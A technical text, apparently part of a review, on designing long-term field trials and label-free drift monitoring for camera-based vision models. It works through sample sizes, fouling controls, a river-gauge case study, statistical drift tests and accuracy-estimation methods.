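A team should write down the measure, the confidence threshold and the largest acceptable loss before it sees any results. It should also choose one main comparison, such as the first September against the second. If it instead compared each of eleven later months with the first, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 43%, assuming the tests were independent.

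The trial should include cameras at the kinds of site where people will use the system, such as dusty, wet, open, wooded, busy and quiet sites. The team should pick sites of each kind at random. Cameras beside a car park are the easiest to include, but they probably get the most cleaning and the fastest repairs.

The baseline comes from the first weeks after installation, when the glass is clean and someone has checked the focus. It has to use the same sampling and labelling rules as every later period. A benchmark score can't replace the baseline because it doesn't include any of the accuracy lost on the first day in the field.

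### Choosing which images to label

Labelling a random sample of frames from each combination of hour and weather, called a stratum, ensures that rare conditions get enough labels. The team should define the strata using timestamps and a nearby weather station, because the model's own output may change with conditions. The team then weights each stratum's accuracy by how common that stratum is. Suppose a model is right on 90% of clear frames and 60% of foggy ones, and 5% of frames are foggy. If half the labelled frames are foggy, the unweighted accuracy is 75%. The weighted accuracy, which is what a user of the camera experiences, is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%.

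To track changes over time, the team should report each month's results in two ways. Weighting the results by that month's actual weather measures the service people received. Using weights fixed at the start of the trial makes it possible to tell whether the system has become worse under the same conditions.

The device must save some images on a timer, whatever the model detects, because no later analysis can recover discarded images of animals the model missed. Vuilliomenet and colleagues therefore include the rules for discarding images in their proposed minimum reporting standards, along with accuracy over the length of the deployment.

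Timed images need little storage. One frame every ten minutes makes 144 a day. Sittinger and colleagues put a full frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels at 0.5 to 1 megabyte, so a year of frames takes up 26 to 53 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary memory card, which someone can collect on the next visit.

The harder problem is that most timed frames are empty. If 20 animals a day pass the camera and each stays in view for 30 seconds, only about one timed frame a day will contain an animal. Looking for misses takes less work if you label a sample of the frames the model classified as empty, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt about how many animals it missed. Where possible, Appel and colleagues checked at least 100 such images from each camera deployment.

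Suppose a model finds animals in 600 images and labels 30,000 others empty, and a reviewer finds no animals in a random 100 of the 30,000. At 95% confidence, up to 3% of the images labeled empty could still contain animals. That would be 900 missed images, so recall could be anywhere between 40% and 100%. Pooling samples from many cameras narrows this range, as does checking more of the images that were labeled empty but had relatively high animal scores, with weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

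### Labels that don't depend on the model

People who label the images should not see the model's answer. Correcting a model's output, as Appel and colleagues did, is faster than labeling from scratch, but a reviewer may accept a plausible mistake. If a model is right on 85% of images and reviewers miss a third of its errors, its measured accuracy is 90%. That 5-point overestimate is as large as the decline researchers would hope to detect in many trials.

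Labellers can also become stricter or more lenient over the months. The team can detect this by mixing some images from the first month, without dates, into every later batch. If the labels for the old images change, the labelling has drifted and the team can correct for it.

A log should record the time of every cleaning, repair, move, software update, change of settings and outage, because any of these could explain a change in accuracy. For example, the underwater station in *Marine life through You Only Look Once's perspective* (2020) recorded from the seabed at Fulehuk, Norway, from March to August 2019. In March it uploaded an image every 6 seconds and used no artificial light at night. In the summer months it uploaded images minutes or hours apart and kept its lamp on day and night. Divers also cleaned algae off the lens from time to time. These were sensible choices for collecting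 pictures, but a difference in accuracy between March and August could come from the lamp, the sampling, the algae, the cleaning or the fish.

### How many images to label

The number of labels depends mainly on the size of the decline that matters. To compare accuracy in two periods, p₁ and p₂, a team needs about this many independent images in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

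The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when accuracy has not changed. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 images per period. For a fall from 90% to 88%, it gives about 3,800.

Neighbouring frames are not independent. If a deer stands in front of a camera for 20 frames, the model will tend to get most of them right or most of them wrong. With m frames per event and a correlation of r between their results, the team has to multiply the number of frames by

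1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The table shows what this does to the 680 images:

| Frames labelled per event | Factor | Frames needed | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 680 | 680 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1,020 | 510 |
| 5 | 3 | 2,050 | 410 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 7,200 | 360 |

Labelling all 20 frames of each event takes more than ten times as much work as labelling one, and it only reduces the number of events needed from 680 to 360. One random frame per event is the best use of a labeller's time where animals are common, but labelling a few frames per event can shorten the wait for enough events where they are rare.

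Recall has to be measured on 680 actual animals, because an empty frame has no animal for the model to miss. If each camera's timed frames catch one animal a day, 20 cameras need 34 days to collect enough. The baseline then covers about five weeks, so the team has to accept a little seasonal change within it.

More frames can't make up for too few cameras. A trial with one camera can measure the change in accuracy at that camera very precisely, but it gives almost no information about the change at others. Suppose the change varies between sites with a standard deviation of 6 points. Even if the team labels every frame perfectly, the average change has a standard error of about 1.9 points with 10 cameras and about 0.95 points with 40.

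### Controls that separate the causes

A falling score doesn't show what caused the fall, so the trial needs comparisons in which only one thing differs. For fouling, the best comparison is a second camera beside the first, with the same view and model, that someone cleans regularly. Suppose recall falls from 0.84 to 0.71 on the uncleaned camera and from 0.85 to 0.81 on the cleaned one. The uncleaned camera lost 13 points and the cleaned one lost 4, so fouling accounts for about 9. Subtracting each camera's starting value removes the small difference between their views. Frequent wiping can scratch the cleaned camera's window and distort the comparison, so the team should inspect or replace the glass.

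The team can test the optics and the sensor without any animals by photographing a fixed reference target, such as a printed card with sharp edges and grey patches. The photos can be taken at night under a lamp of constant brightness. Blurred edges suggest dirt or a shift in focus, and new bright dots suggest defective pixels. The card and the lamp age, so the team has to check them too.

*Neutrino telescopes under the ocean* describes a careful version of this arrangement. Physicists planning an undersea detector needed to know how quickly glass spheres would get dirty. They put lights in one sphere and sensors in another, monitored the lights continuously so that a fading lamp would not look like dirty glass, and pointed the sensors in several directions. In three months, the signal from the upward-facing sensor fell by 60%, while the others lost less. The signals also rose suddenly when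 the current was strong, probably because it washed off some of the growth. Readings taken only at the start and end would not have shown these recoveries.

For software changes, the device can repeat the replay test at every visit.

The team can remove the effect of a changing class mix by weighting each class's accuracy by its share of the baseline mix, as in the deer and fox example. This works poorly for rare classes. If only five foxes pass in a month, one error changes the accuracy for foxes by 20 points. If foxes make up 10% of the baseline mix, that error changes the total by 2 points.

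Dirt does more harm in low sun, so a twin camera that shows a 9-point effect in January might show only a 3-point effect in June. The team should repeat the comparison each season.

### Why one year is not enough

The first year of data from a single camera can't separate the effects of season and ageing, because each calendar month occurs at only one camera age. If a camera is installed in September and its recall falls from 0.84 to 0.71 by January, the loss could come from winter, four months of ageing, or both. More images or a more elaborate statistical model would not help.

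With a second year of data, researchers can compare the same month across years. A fall in recall from 0.84 one September to 0.80 the next suggests that the camera's performance has declined. Conditions may have differed between the two Septembers, so a third year of data or a record of conditions makes that conclusion safer.

A control can give an answer sooner. If the team installs a new camera beside the old one in December, in January it can compare two cameras of different ages under the same weather and with the same animals. A recall of 0.77 on the new camera and 0.71 on the old one would put the effect of dirt and wear at 6 points. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of lasting changes in the scene, such as a bush that has grown into the view, because they affect both cameras.

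A trial can also compare data collected under matching conditions. *Buoy observation of high frequency ocean wave energy* (2025) compares readings from the start and end of successive buoy deployments at the same wind speeds. Without this, low readings from a calm final month could be mistaken for a fault in the buoy. A camera team could likewise compare overcast mornings in the first and twelfth months, although this only accounts for the conditions the team has recorded.

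Some damage takes longer than a year to appear. On one buoy deployed in January 2015, growth became a problem only in June or July 2016. *Long term study of sedimentation and biofouling at Cascadia Basin* (2025) covers 53 months of measurements from light sensors on the Pacific seabed. The upward-facing glass began to lose transparency rapidly after about two and a half years. A one-year trial there would have missed this, although three months were enough to show heavy fouling in the earlier undersea test. Neither study used cameras, but both show that a trial's result holds only for the period and place it covered.

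### Cameras that fail during the trial

The cameras that stop working are often the ones in the worst conditions, and losing them can make the remaining results look better. Suppose 20 cameras start with an accuracy of 90%. Fourteen stay there, while six at wet sites drop to 60% by month six and then stop working. The average rises from 81% in month six to 90% in month seven because the six failed cameras are no longer counted, although none of the others has improved.

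The team should report the number of working cameras with every result and compare those cameras with their own baseline. It can also calculate upper and lower limits for the month-seven average, which would be 93% if the six failed cameras had been right on every image and 63% if they had been wrong on every image. The lower figure is fairer for a user who depends on all 20 sites, since a failed camera detects nothing.

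Memory cards from failed cameras may hold the most informative images of the trial, so they are worth a special trip to collect. A replacement camera should have its own record, because combining its results with the old camera's would hide the decline before the failure.

Partial failures cause a similar bias. Appel and colleagues' cameras were active for between 13 and 1,731 days, so an average over all images gives far more weight to the cameras that lasted. The insect cameras that Sittinger and colleagues built shortened their recordings when the batteries ran low, so they captured fewer images in dull weather.

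### Two and a half years beside rivers in Saxony

One of the most complete long trials used fixed cameras to measure water levels at four river sites in Saxony, Germany, from late 2021 to June 2024 (Blanch, Grundmann and colleagues, 2026, *AI image-based method for a robust automatic real-time water level monitoring*). Every 15 minutes, each camera sent an image to a central server, where a neural network marked the pixels that showed water. Software then located the water's edge on a three-dimensional model of the bank, using markers at known positions, and calculated the water level. The trial processed almost 218,000 images.

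Three of the sites had official gauges, which measured the level independently with floats and air-bubble sensors. This solved the labelling problem, because every image came with a reference value that owed nothing to the model. These are the results for individual readings over the whole period:

| Station | Where the water meets the bank | Average error | Readings within 2 cm of the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
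| Lauenstein | Concrete wall | 1.26 cm | 89.1% |
| Großschönau | Walls at high water, rocks and plants at low water | 1.75 cm | 75.3% |
| Elbersdorf | Plants that often hide the edge | 2.66 cm | 57.4% |

In the first 180 days, the average errors at the three stations were all between 1.24 and 1.78 cm. Accuracy then stayed about the same at Lauenstein, fell somewhat at Großschönau, and fell much more at Elbersdorf. The whole-period figures understate the change at Elbersdorf because they include the first 180 days. If readings were spread evenly over the station's 917 days, its average error after day 180 was at least 2.9 cm.

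Blanch and colleagues attribute the increase to floods that damaged or moved some of the markers, plants that covered others, and a camera calibration that nobody had updated in more than two years. At Elbersdorf, the readings jumped in July 2023 on days when workers cut back the vegetation. Nobody could have predicted these problems from the network's benchmark score, 98.9% of pixels correct on 30 test images, because the benchmark includes neither the markers nor the calibration.

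This is good evidence that a camera system can stay accurate for years at one site and get worse at another, but weaker evidence of how fast a system ages. Recording began in late 2021, so the first 180 days at Elbersdorf probably fell mostly in winter and spring, before the summer growth that caused the most trouble. The station also gained an infrared lamp in November 2022, which added night images that the early period lacked. Comparing only daytime images from the same months of 2022 and 2023 would remove both problems.

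The correction could also hide a trend in the error. The team shifted all of a station's readings by the same amount, between 1 and 3 cm, chosen to give the best average agreement with the gauge over the entire trial. Suppose a camera's error grows steadily from 0 to 4 cm. A shift of 2 cm turns this into errors from −2 to +2 cm. The average size of the error falls from 2 cm to 1 cm, and the last day looks no worse than the first. Setting the shift during the baseline period and keeping it fixed would avoid this.

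The accuracy figures also leave out some failures. The software rejected images that were too blurry, and a final filter removed the 1.2 to 2.6% of remaining readings that disagreed most with the gauge. An operator at a river without a gauge could not apply that filter. Still, at least 95% of the images at the three gauged stations produced a reading that passed every check, so the exclusions change the largest reported errors more than the typical ones.

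Two features limit what the trial shows about frozen models on edge hardware. The team improved the network by adding difficult images to its training data. The project's own cameras supplied 145 of the 1,337 daytime images and all 146 night images, so the network may have trained on conditions from the period in which it was tested. The network also ran on a server, so the trial tested the cameras and the sites but not a small computer in summer heat.

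### Long deployments that leave accuracy open

The insect cameras in southwestern Germany ran their detector on the device, through heat that brought the camera's chip to 81°C. Sittinger and colleagues report recording times, battery levels, temperature and humidity for the season, and they noticed no moisture build-up in any of the five housings. This is useful evidence that the hardware can last from May to September. It doesn't show whether accuracy held up over those months, because the team checked the classifier only on images from the last weeks of the season.

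| Study | Duration | Cameras | Source of the correct answers | Accuracy over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanch and colleagues | About 2.5 years | 4 at rivers, 3 of them with gauges | Official gauges | First 180 days and whole period |
| Appel and colleagues | About 3 years of test images | 158 wildlife camera stations | People reviewing the model's answers | One result for the whole test period |
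| Sittinger and colleagues | 4 months | 5 in meadows | People reviewing the classifier's answers | One check, from 11 August to 18 September |

The underwater camera off the Catalan coast produced a monthly record of a frozen classifier's accuracy, which these three lack. But there was no second camera kept clean for comparison, so the effect of algae can't be separated from the effect of the season.

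The insect camera study could have answered the question with only modest changes. The team could have saved a full frame every few minutes during recording, then labelled equal samples from May, July and September without looking at the detector's boxes. During the season, the team changed the printed flower sheet on four of the five cameras and varied the recording times from month to month. Both changes were reasonable in a test of a new design, but Sittinger and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the insect counts because of them. In a longitudinal trial, the sheet and the schedule would have to stay the same, or change on only some cameras so that the others could serve as a comparison.

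## Monitoring a deployed model without labels

After a field trial ends, most cameras keep running with nobody labelling their images. A drift monitor compares a camera's recent images or model outputs with those from a reference period, such as the first weeks after installation, and raises an alarm when they differ. It takes few resources to run every day, but it can't measure accuracy directly.

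### Three different questions

A monitor may look for a change in the images, a change in the model's answers, or a fall in accuracy. Each can happen without the other two:

| Event | Images changed | Answers changed | Accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grass turns brown, and the detector finds deer as well as before | Yes | No | No |
| A software update raises every confidence slightly, but no box crosses the threshold | No | Yes | No |
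| Biologists decide to count only adult salmon | No | No | Yes |

The weather-based alarm in the Aalborg thermal study mostly addressed the first question.

The last event in the table is the hardest to detect because it changes nothing that the device records. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a similar case with simulated survey data. A classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the three kinds of monitor on its 22 inputs gave a reliable alarm.

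### Comparing images with a reference period

The simplest monitors reduce each image to a few numbers, such as its brightness and sharpness, or the features the model computes just before its output. They test whether those numbers have changed.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. Let F(z) be the share of images with a value of z or less. The test finds the largest difference between the two periods at any z:

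D = max |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|

Suppose 30% of 200 reference images have a brightness below 80, compared with 48% of 200 recent ones, and the difference is smaller at every other brightness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest such difference, is then 0.18. For sets of n and m images, chance alone produces a D above about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.136 here, so the test raises an alarm. With only 50 recent images, the limit would be 0.215 and the same difference would not raise one.

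Testing more features makes a false alarm more likely. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so with 32 features and an overall rate of 5%, each test uses a threshold of about 0.16%.

Separate tests can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose bright images used to be sharp and dark ones blurred, but low sun on a dirty lens now blurs the bright ones instead. The shares of bright and blurred images may stay the same, and every KS test would pass. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this, because it compares all the features together. It starts from the similarity of two images with features a and b:

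k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

This is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, with σ setting how quickly. The test then compares similarity within each period with similarity between the periods:

MMD² = average k within reference + average k within recent − 2 × average k between them

For example, if one feature has values of 0 and 1 in the reference period and 2 and 3 now, and σ is 4, the similarity within each pair is 0.779 and the average similarity between the pairs is 0.405. MMD² is then 0.779 + 0.779 − 2 × 0.405 = 0.748. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the program shuffles the images between the two periods many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If only 5 of 1,000 shuffles give a value as large, the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

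The amount of computation matters on a small computer. Comparing 1,000 images with 1,000 others takes about two million similarity calculations, while the KS test only has to sort each feature.

### Comparing predicted classes

A monitor can also count the model's answers. Suppose a classifier labelled 895 of 1,000 reference animals as deer and 105 as foxes, and this month it labelled 140 as deer and 60 as foxes. The chi-squared test compares each count O with the count E expected if the shares had stayed the same:

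X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Foxes make up 165 of the 1,200 animals overall, so the expected count this month is 27.5 foxes. The chi-squared statistic, summed over all four cells, is 53.4, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84 for two classes. The shares have clearly changed, but the test cannot identify the cause. More foxes may be passing, or the model may be mislabelling more deer.

### Adding up small changes

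A slow change may never look unusual on any single day. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small daily deviations until they matter. Each day the program computes

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − baseline − allowance)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. The allowance absorbs ordinary variation, and the max stops a run of good days from hiding a later problem.

Suppose 10% of a camera's detections normally have low confidence, with a standard deviation of 2 points from day to day. With an allowance of 1 point and a limit of 8, a week might look like this:

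| Day | Low-confidence detections | Added to the sum | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9% | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 12% | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 12% | +1 | 4 |
| 6 | 14% | +3 | 7 |
| 7 | 13% | +2 | 9, alarm |

An alarm triggered only when a single day exceeded the baseline by three standard deviations, or 16%, would not have gone off all week. If daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings detect a lasting rise of 2 points after about 8 days and cause a false alarm about once every 11 months.

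CUSUM is suited to detecting gradual changes, such as dust building up on a camera from week to week, and it needs to store only one number. It also accumulates the changes that autumn brings, so a monitor with a summer baseline will probably raise an alarm every year. A baseline from the same month of the previous year would avoid this, once that data exists.

### How well the tests detect change

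*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known comparison of drift tests. It used two standard image collections, handwritten digits and small colour photos, which were changed by adding noise, rotating images or removing some of one class. The best method overall ran KS tests on a classifier's probabilities for each class. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. This method is convenient for a camera because the deployed classifier already computes those probabilities.

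Changes that affected only some images were harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the method detected 84% of changes that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one in ten. An hour of fog a day affects about 4% of evenly spaced images, so a test that pools the whole day could easily miss it. Testing each hour separately would help, though it leaves fewer images per test.

The study also shows that a detected change can be harmless. When the reference photos showed objects from one side and the new photos showed them from the other, the tests correctly reported a change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. One test even found a harmless difference between the original training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes slanted differently.

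*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced results for three of these methods, with average deviations of 3 to 5 points. It also found that when both the images and the class mix changed, all three tests caught every case with 1,000 images of digits, but only about 60% of cases with colour photos. Outdoor scenes vary far more than either collection, so detection rates for digits are a poor guide to how well the tests would work with a field camera.

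The newest comparison, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026), uses aerial photos. Almansour and Tonguz trained a classifier that was right on 98.2% of images from its own collection and 84.4% of images from another. They then tried to detect the change from groups of 16, 32 or 64 images. The Cramér-von Mises test, which is related to the KS test, detected it reliably even with 16 images, while some other tests needed more.

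That is a strong result for such small groups, but the main results don't include a false alarm rate for unchanged groups. The change was also an abrupt switch between two collections, which is much easier to detect than a slowly thickening film. Methods that judged each image alone did poorly. To catch 95% of the images from the new collection, they would also have flagged 83 to 88% of the ordinary ones.

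### Ten false alarms a day

If an operator runs a drift test with a 1% false alarm rate on 1,000 cameras every day, it will raise about 10 false alarms a day. If five cameras have harmful drift and the test catches four of them, someone has to investigate about 14 alarms to find the 4 real ones.

Lowering the rate to 0.001% per camera would cut this to one false alarm every 100 days across all the cameras. But in the brightness example, the difference needed to trigger an alarm at each camera would rise from 0.16 to 0.25, so the test would no longer detect the change of 0.18.

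The true false-alarm rate may also be much higher than the nominal one, because standard tests treat neighbouring frames as independent. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem for future work. Using one frame per event, as in a field trial, reduces the problem.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of daily checks on census records that never changed. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Fifty records leave only about five per bin, so chance alone produces large differences. An operator who applied the index to the few dozen animals that pass a camera each week would probably get constant alarms.

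The KS test did much better, averaging less than half a day with false alarms per 30 days. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the figures in the study's detailed tables are identical with and without it. If the 14 features are independent and each is tested at 5%, an uncorrected test should raise an alarm on about half of all days. The "standard" version therefore probably already included the correction.

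An operator can measure a monitor's false alarm rate by running it on reference weeks held out from its comparison data. The response to an alarm should take little work, such as labelling 50 recent images. Retraining straight away is risky, since on StreamTrap's wildlife cameras, measures of how unusual the images were did no better than chance at predicting the benefit of an update.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

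Some methods try to estimate field accuracy directly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed one that an operator can set up in a few minutes. The operator first runs the model on labelled validation images that it was not trained on. If the model is right on 90% of them, the operator finds the confidence threshold that it exceeds on 90% of them, say 0.62. If the model's confidence then exceeds 0.62 on 78% of the field images, its estimated field accuracy is 78%.

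The obvious alternative is to average the model's confidences, but models are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. The threshold method only needs the share of images above the threshold to fall in step with accuracy. Garg and colleagues compared the two after adjusting confidences to match accuracy on the validation images. These are the average errors in the estimates, in percentage points, using a version of the threshold method that replaces confidence with entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

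| Changed images | Average confidence | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|
| New images for ImageNet's classes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| 17 groups of living things, familiar types | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 17 groups of living things, new types | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 groups of objects, new types | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the rows with new types, the class stays the same but its members are unfamiliar, as if a model trained on red foxes were shown arctic foxes. An error of 11 to 18 points is larger than most declines an operator would want to detect. The method works best when picture quality or source changes and is least reliable when new kinds of animal appear.

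### One set of pictures, two accuracies

Better methods can reduce these errors, but none can work for every possible change. Garg and colleagues proved this, and a small invented example shows the reason. A camera photographs hoverflies and wasps, and some pictures are too blurred to tell them apart:

| Picture | Reference period | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Clear hoverfly | 72% | 40% |
| Blurred, could be either | 23% | 35% |
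| Clear wasp | 5% | 25% |

The model classifies every clear picture correctly and labels every blurred one "hoverfly". In the reference period, 23 of every 100 pictures were blurred, and 18 of those 23 showed hoverflies, so accuracy was 95%.

If each kind of picture is still as likely as before to show a hoverfly, the model is right on 78% of the blurred pictures and its overall accuracy is 92%. If wasps have instead become as common as hoverflies, while each insect blurs as often as before, only 10 of the 35 blurred insects are hoverflies and accuracy is 75%.

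The pictures are the same in both cases, so no program can determine from them alone whether 92% or 75% is correct. It has to assume one kind of change, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on that assumption. An ecologist who knows that wasps peak in late summer might have good reason to assume the second kind. Labelling a few dozen blurred insects by another method, such as a trap beside the camera, would show which figure is right.

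### When the detector returns no box

Confidence-based estimates have a further problem with detectors, because an animal that the detector misses gets no confidence score. Suppose 100 animals pass, the detector finds 80, and 72 of those 80 boxes exceed the confidence threshold. Mud then covers half the view, and the detector finds only 40 of the next 100 animals, with 36 boxes above the threshold. The share of boxes above the threshold is 90% both times, so the estimate stays the same while recall falls from 0.80 to 0.40. If mud covers the whole view, the device reports an empty scene and produces no low-confidence boxes.

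If a dirty lens halves the number of detections, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart of daily counts would flag the drop, but a quiet week can produce the same drop. A soiling detector, a fixed reference target or a clean camera nearby can help distinguish a dirty lens from a quiet week.

*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) describes a second network trained to read an object detector's internal features, which exist even when the detector returns no box. For each layer, the method averages the features into one map per frame and stacks the maps from ten frames. The network combines the stacks from several layers and predicts which of five ranges the detector's mAP falls into. A predicted mAP below 0.4 triggers an alarm.

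The team trained each detector on one driving dataset and the monitor on a second, then tested both on a third. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of acceptable windows, the monitor caught 88 to 95% of the bad ones. A simpler monitor that used only box confidences, overlaps and sizes caught 8 to 21%. The monitor added 3.3 milliseconds to the detector's 28 on a powerful graphics card and increased memory use by about a fifth.

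This is good evidence that internal features contain information that the boxes lack. The comparison with the simpler monitor is less certain, because that monitor's published scores for two detectors are the same numbers in a different order, which suggests a copying error. A 5% false alarm rate is also high for continuous video. At one ten-frame window a second, it would produce a false alarm about every 20 seconds, so a usable system would have to wait for several bad windows in a row before raising an alarm.

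The monitor also needs labelled training examples in which the detector performs poorly. If those come from night driving, the monitor may not detect the effect of algae on a window. The test covered a change of dataset, not months of ageing.

Two methods from 2025 use the detector's boxes. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) alters each image in several ways and measures how well the detector's boxes agree across the versions. It reports over 90% agreement with F1 and two other scores that need labels. Running the detector several times per image would be a lot of computation for a small device, though an hourly sample might be feasible. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses boxes that most detectors already produce. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes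 for one object and then discards the duplicates. The paper's score measures how closely the discarded boxes match the kept ones and how high their confidence was.

The evidence for these two methods comes from public image collections and artificially degraded images, so it is unclear whether either would track a detector's accuracy through a season outdoors. Both also depend on the boxes the detector predicts, and a detector behind a muddy lens can predict none in any version of an image.

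### Random audits

Estimating a deployed model's error rate requires some labelled images, but a few can be enough. In the simplest audit, people label a random sample of frames each week, including frames in which the model found nothing. Labelling only low-confidence images would miss confident mistakes and exaggerate the error rate.

If a team labels one random frame a week from each of 1,000 cameras, it can estimate their average accuracy to within about 2 points when that accuracy is 90%. But a single faulty camera would be almost impossible to detect from the average, because even a complete failure lowers it by only about 0.1 points. Grouping the results by model version, housing or type of site would reveal problems that affect a whole group. Drift alarms can help the team choose individual cameras for extra labeling, as long as it keeps those labels out of the random sample.

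### Tests that stay valid when repeated

Each extra test in an audit adds to the chance of a false alarm, as in a field trial. Running each test on all the labels collected so far doesn't solve this, because an ordinary confidence interval is only valid for a single test at a sample size chosen in advance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, replace that interval with a bound that holds at every moment at once. Their test has three steps:

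1. Calculate an upper bound U on the error rate from labelled reference images.
2. Update a lower bound L on the field error rate as new labels arrive.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then below a limit chosen in advance, however often someone checks. In one of their simulations, 1,000 reference labels put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the estimated error. If the reference error is 10%, the margin is similar and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds when L passes 17.5%. A rise to 16% exceeds the tolerance but may never trigger an alarm. More reference labels would reduce the margin, so the alarm could detect smaller increases.

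Because the test uses labels, it can avoid raising an alarm over harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it images that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line, or shifted sideways. Only the sideways shift consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm, even though it looks the least serious to a person.

When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to a rise in error after a long good period. If the error is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 15%. One solution is to start a new test every day and respond to the first alarm from any of them, but this no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. If each test has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms at one camera come at least 100 days apart on average,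 so 1,000 cameras could again produce up to 10 a day.

Large drops in accuracy are quicker to detect than small ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for one detection method, the expected delay is shorter when error increases more.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A large model on a server can label far more images than people can, but it makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small hand-labelled sample to correct for them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

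error = disagreement on unlabelled images + (true error − disagreement) on labelled images

where disagreement is how often the deployed model and the large model give different answers. Suppose they disagree on 12% of 1,000 unlabelled images. On 100 hand-labelled images, the deployed model is wrong 16% of the time but disagrees with the large model only 11% of the time, because the two share some mistakes. The estimated error is 12% + (16% − 11%) = 17%.

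The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the large model is poor, though a better model makes the estimate more precise. The method can also give the large model's labels less weight when they don't help.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on small photos with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A test that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

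The delay after the true crossing therefore fell from about 200 labels to 160. The saving is useful but modest, and an operator who labels one image a day from a camera would still wait more than five months. The team also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. For most operators, pooling labels from similar cameras will probably save more time than a better formula.

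### Nazar: monitoring from the device to the cloud

*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) is a complete monitoring system for models on phones. After each prediction, the device marks the image as possible drift if the model's confidence is below 0.9. It sends the result of this check to a server with the time, place, device and model version, and the server adds the weather. By default, the device also uploads 1% of its images.

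The server then looks for conditions that the marked images share. In a small example from the paper, both images taken in snow are marked, and so is one of the three taken on clear days. Snowy images are three times as likely to be marked, so the system suggests snow as the cause. Looking across many devices makes sense because the mark on a single image is unreliable. On a test set in which half the images were damaged, the marks reached an F1 score of 0.73, while marking every image would have scored 0.67.

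In seven of eight simulated weather scenarios, the server grouped the images by cause perfectly. But Hao and colleagues had added artificial rain, snow and fog to photos on exactly the days when the weather records reported them. Weather records don't include a smear on one lens or a spider's web, and they acknowledge that someone would have to investigate causes missing from the log by hand.

Once Nazar finds a cause, it uses Tent to adapt the model to it without labels. In a test with clean images and 16 kinds of damage, adapting to each separately raised average accuracy from 38.7% to 61.5%. The adapted models flagged damaged images no more often than clean ones, even though accuracy on clean images was higher, at about 75%. Tent makes a model more confident, so an alarm based on confidence can stop flagging images while much of the accuracy loss remains.

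### What to compute on the device and what to send

Nazar suits phones with a good connection. A field camera that analyses one frame a second would produce 86,400 log entries a day. At 50 bytes each, the entries would take up 4.3 megabytes, and 1% of the full frames would add several hundred megabytes. A long-range radio link that carries messages of under 250 bytes could not handle either.

The device can instead summarise a day in one message:

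| Content | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Number of detections in each of 20 confidence ranges | 40 |
| Number of detections in each of 27 classes | 54 |
| Frames analysed, and frames with no detection | 8 |
| Average and spread of brightness, contrast and sharpness | 12 |
| Temperature, battery, processing delay, replay mismatches and model version | 16 |

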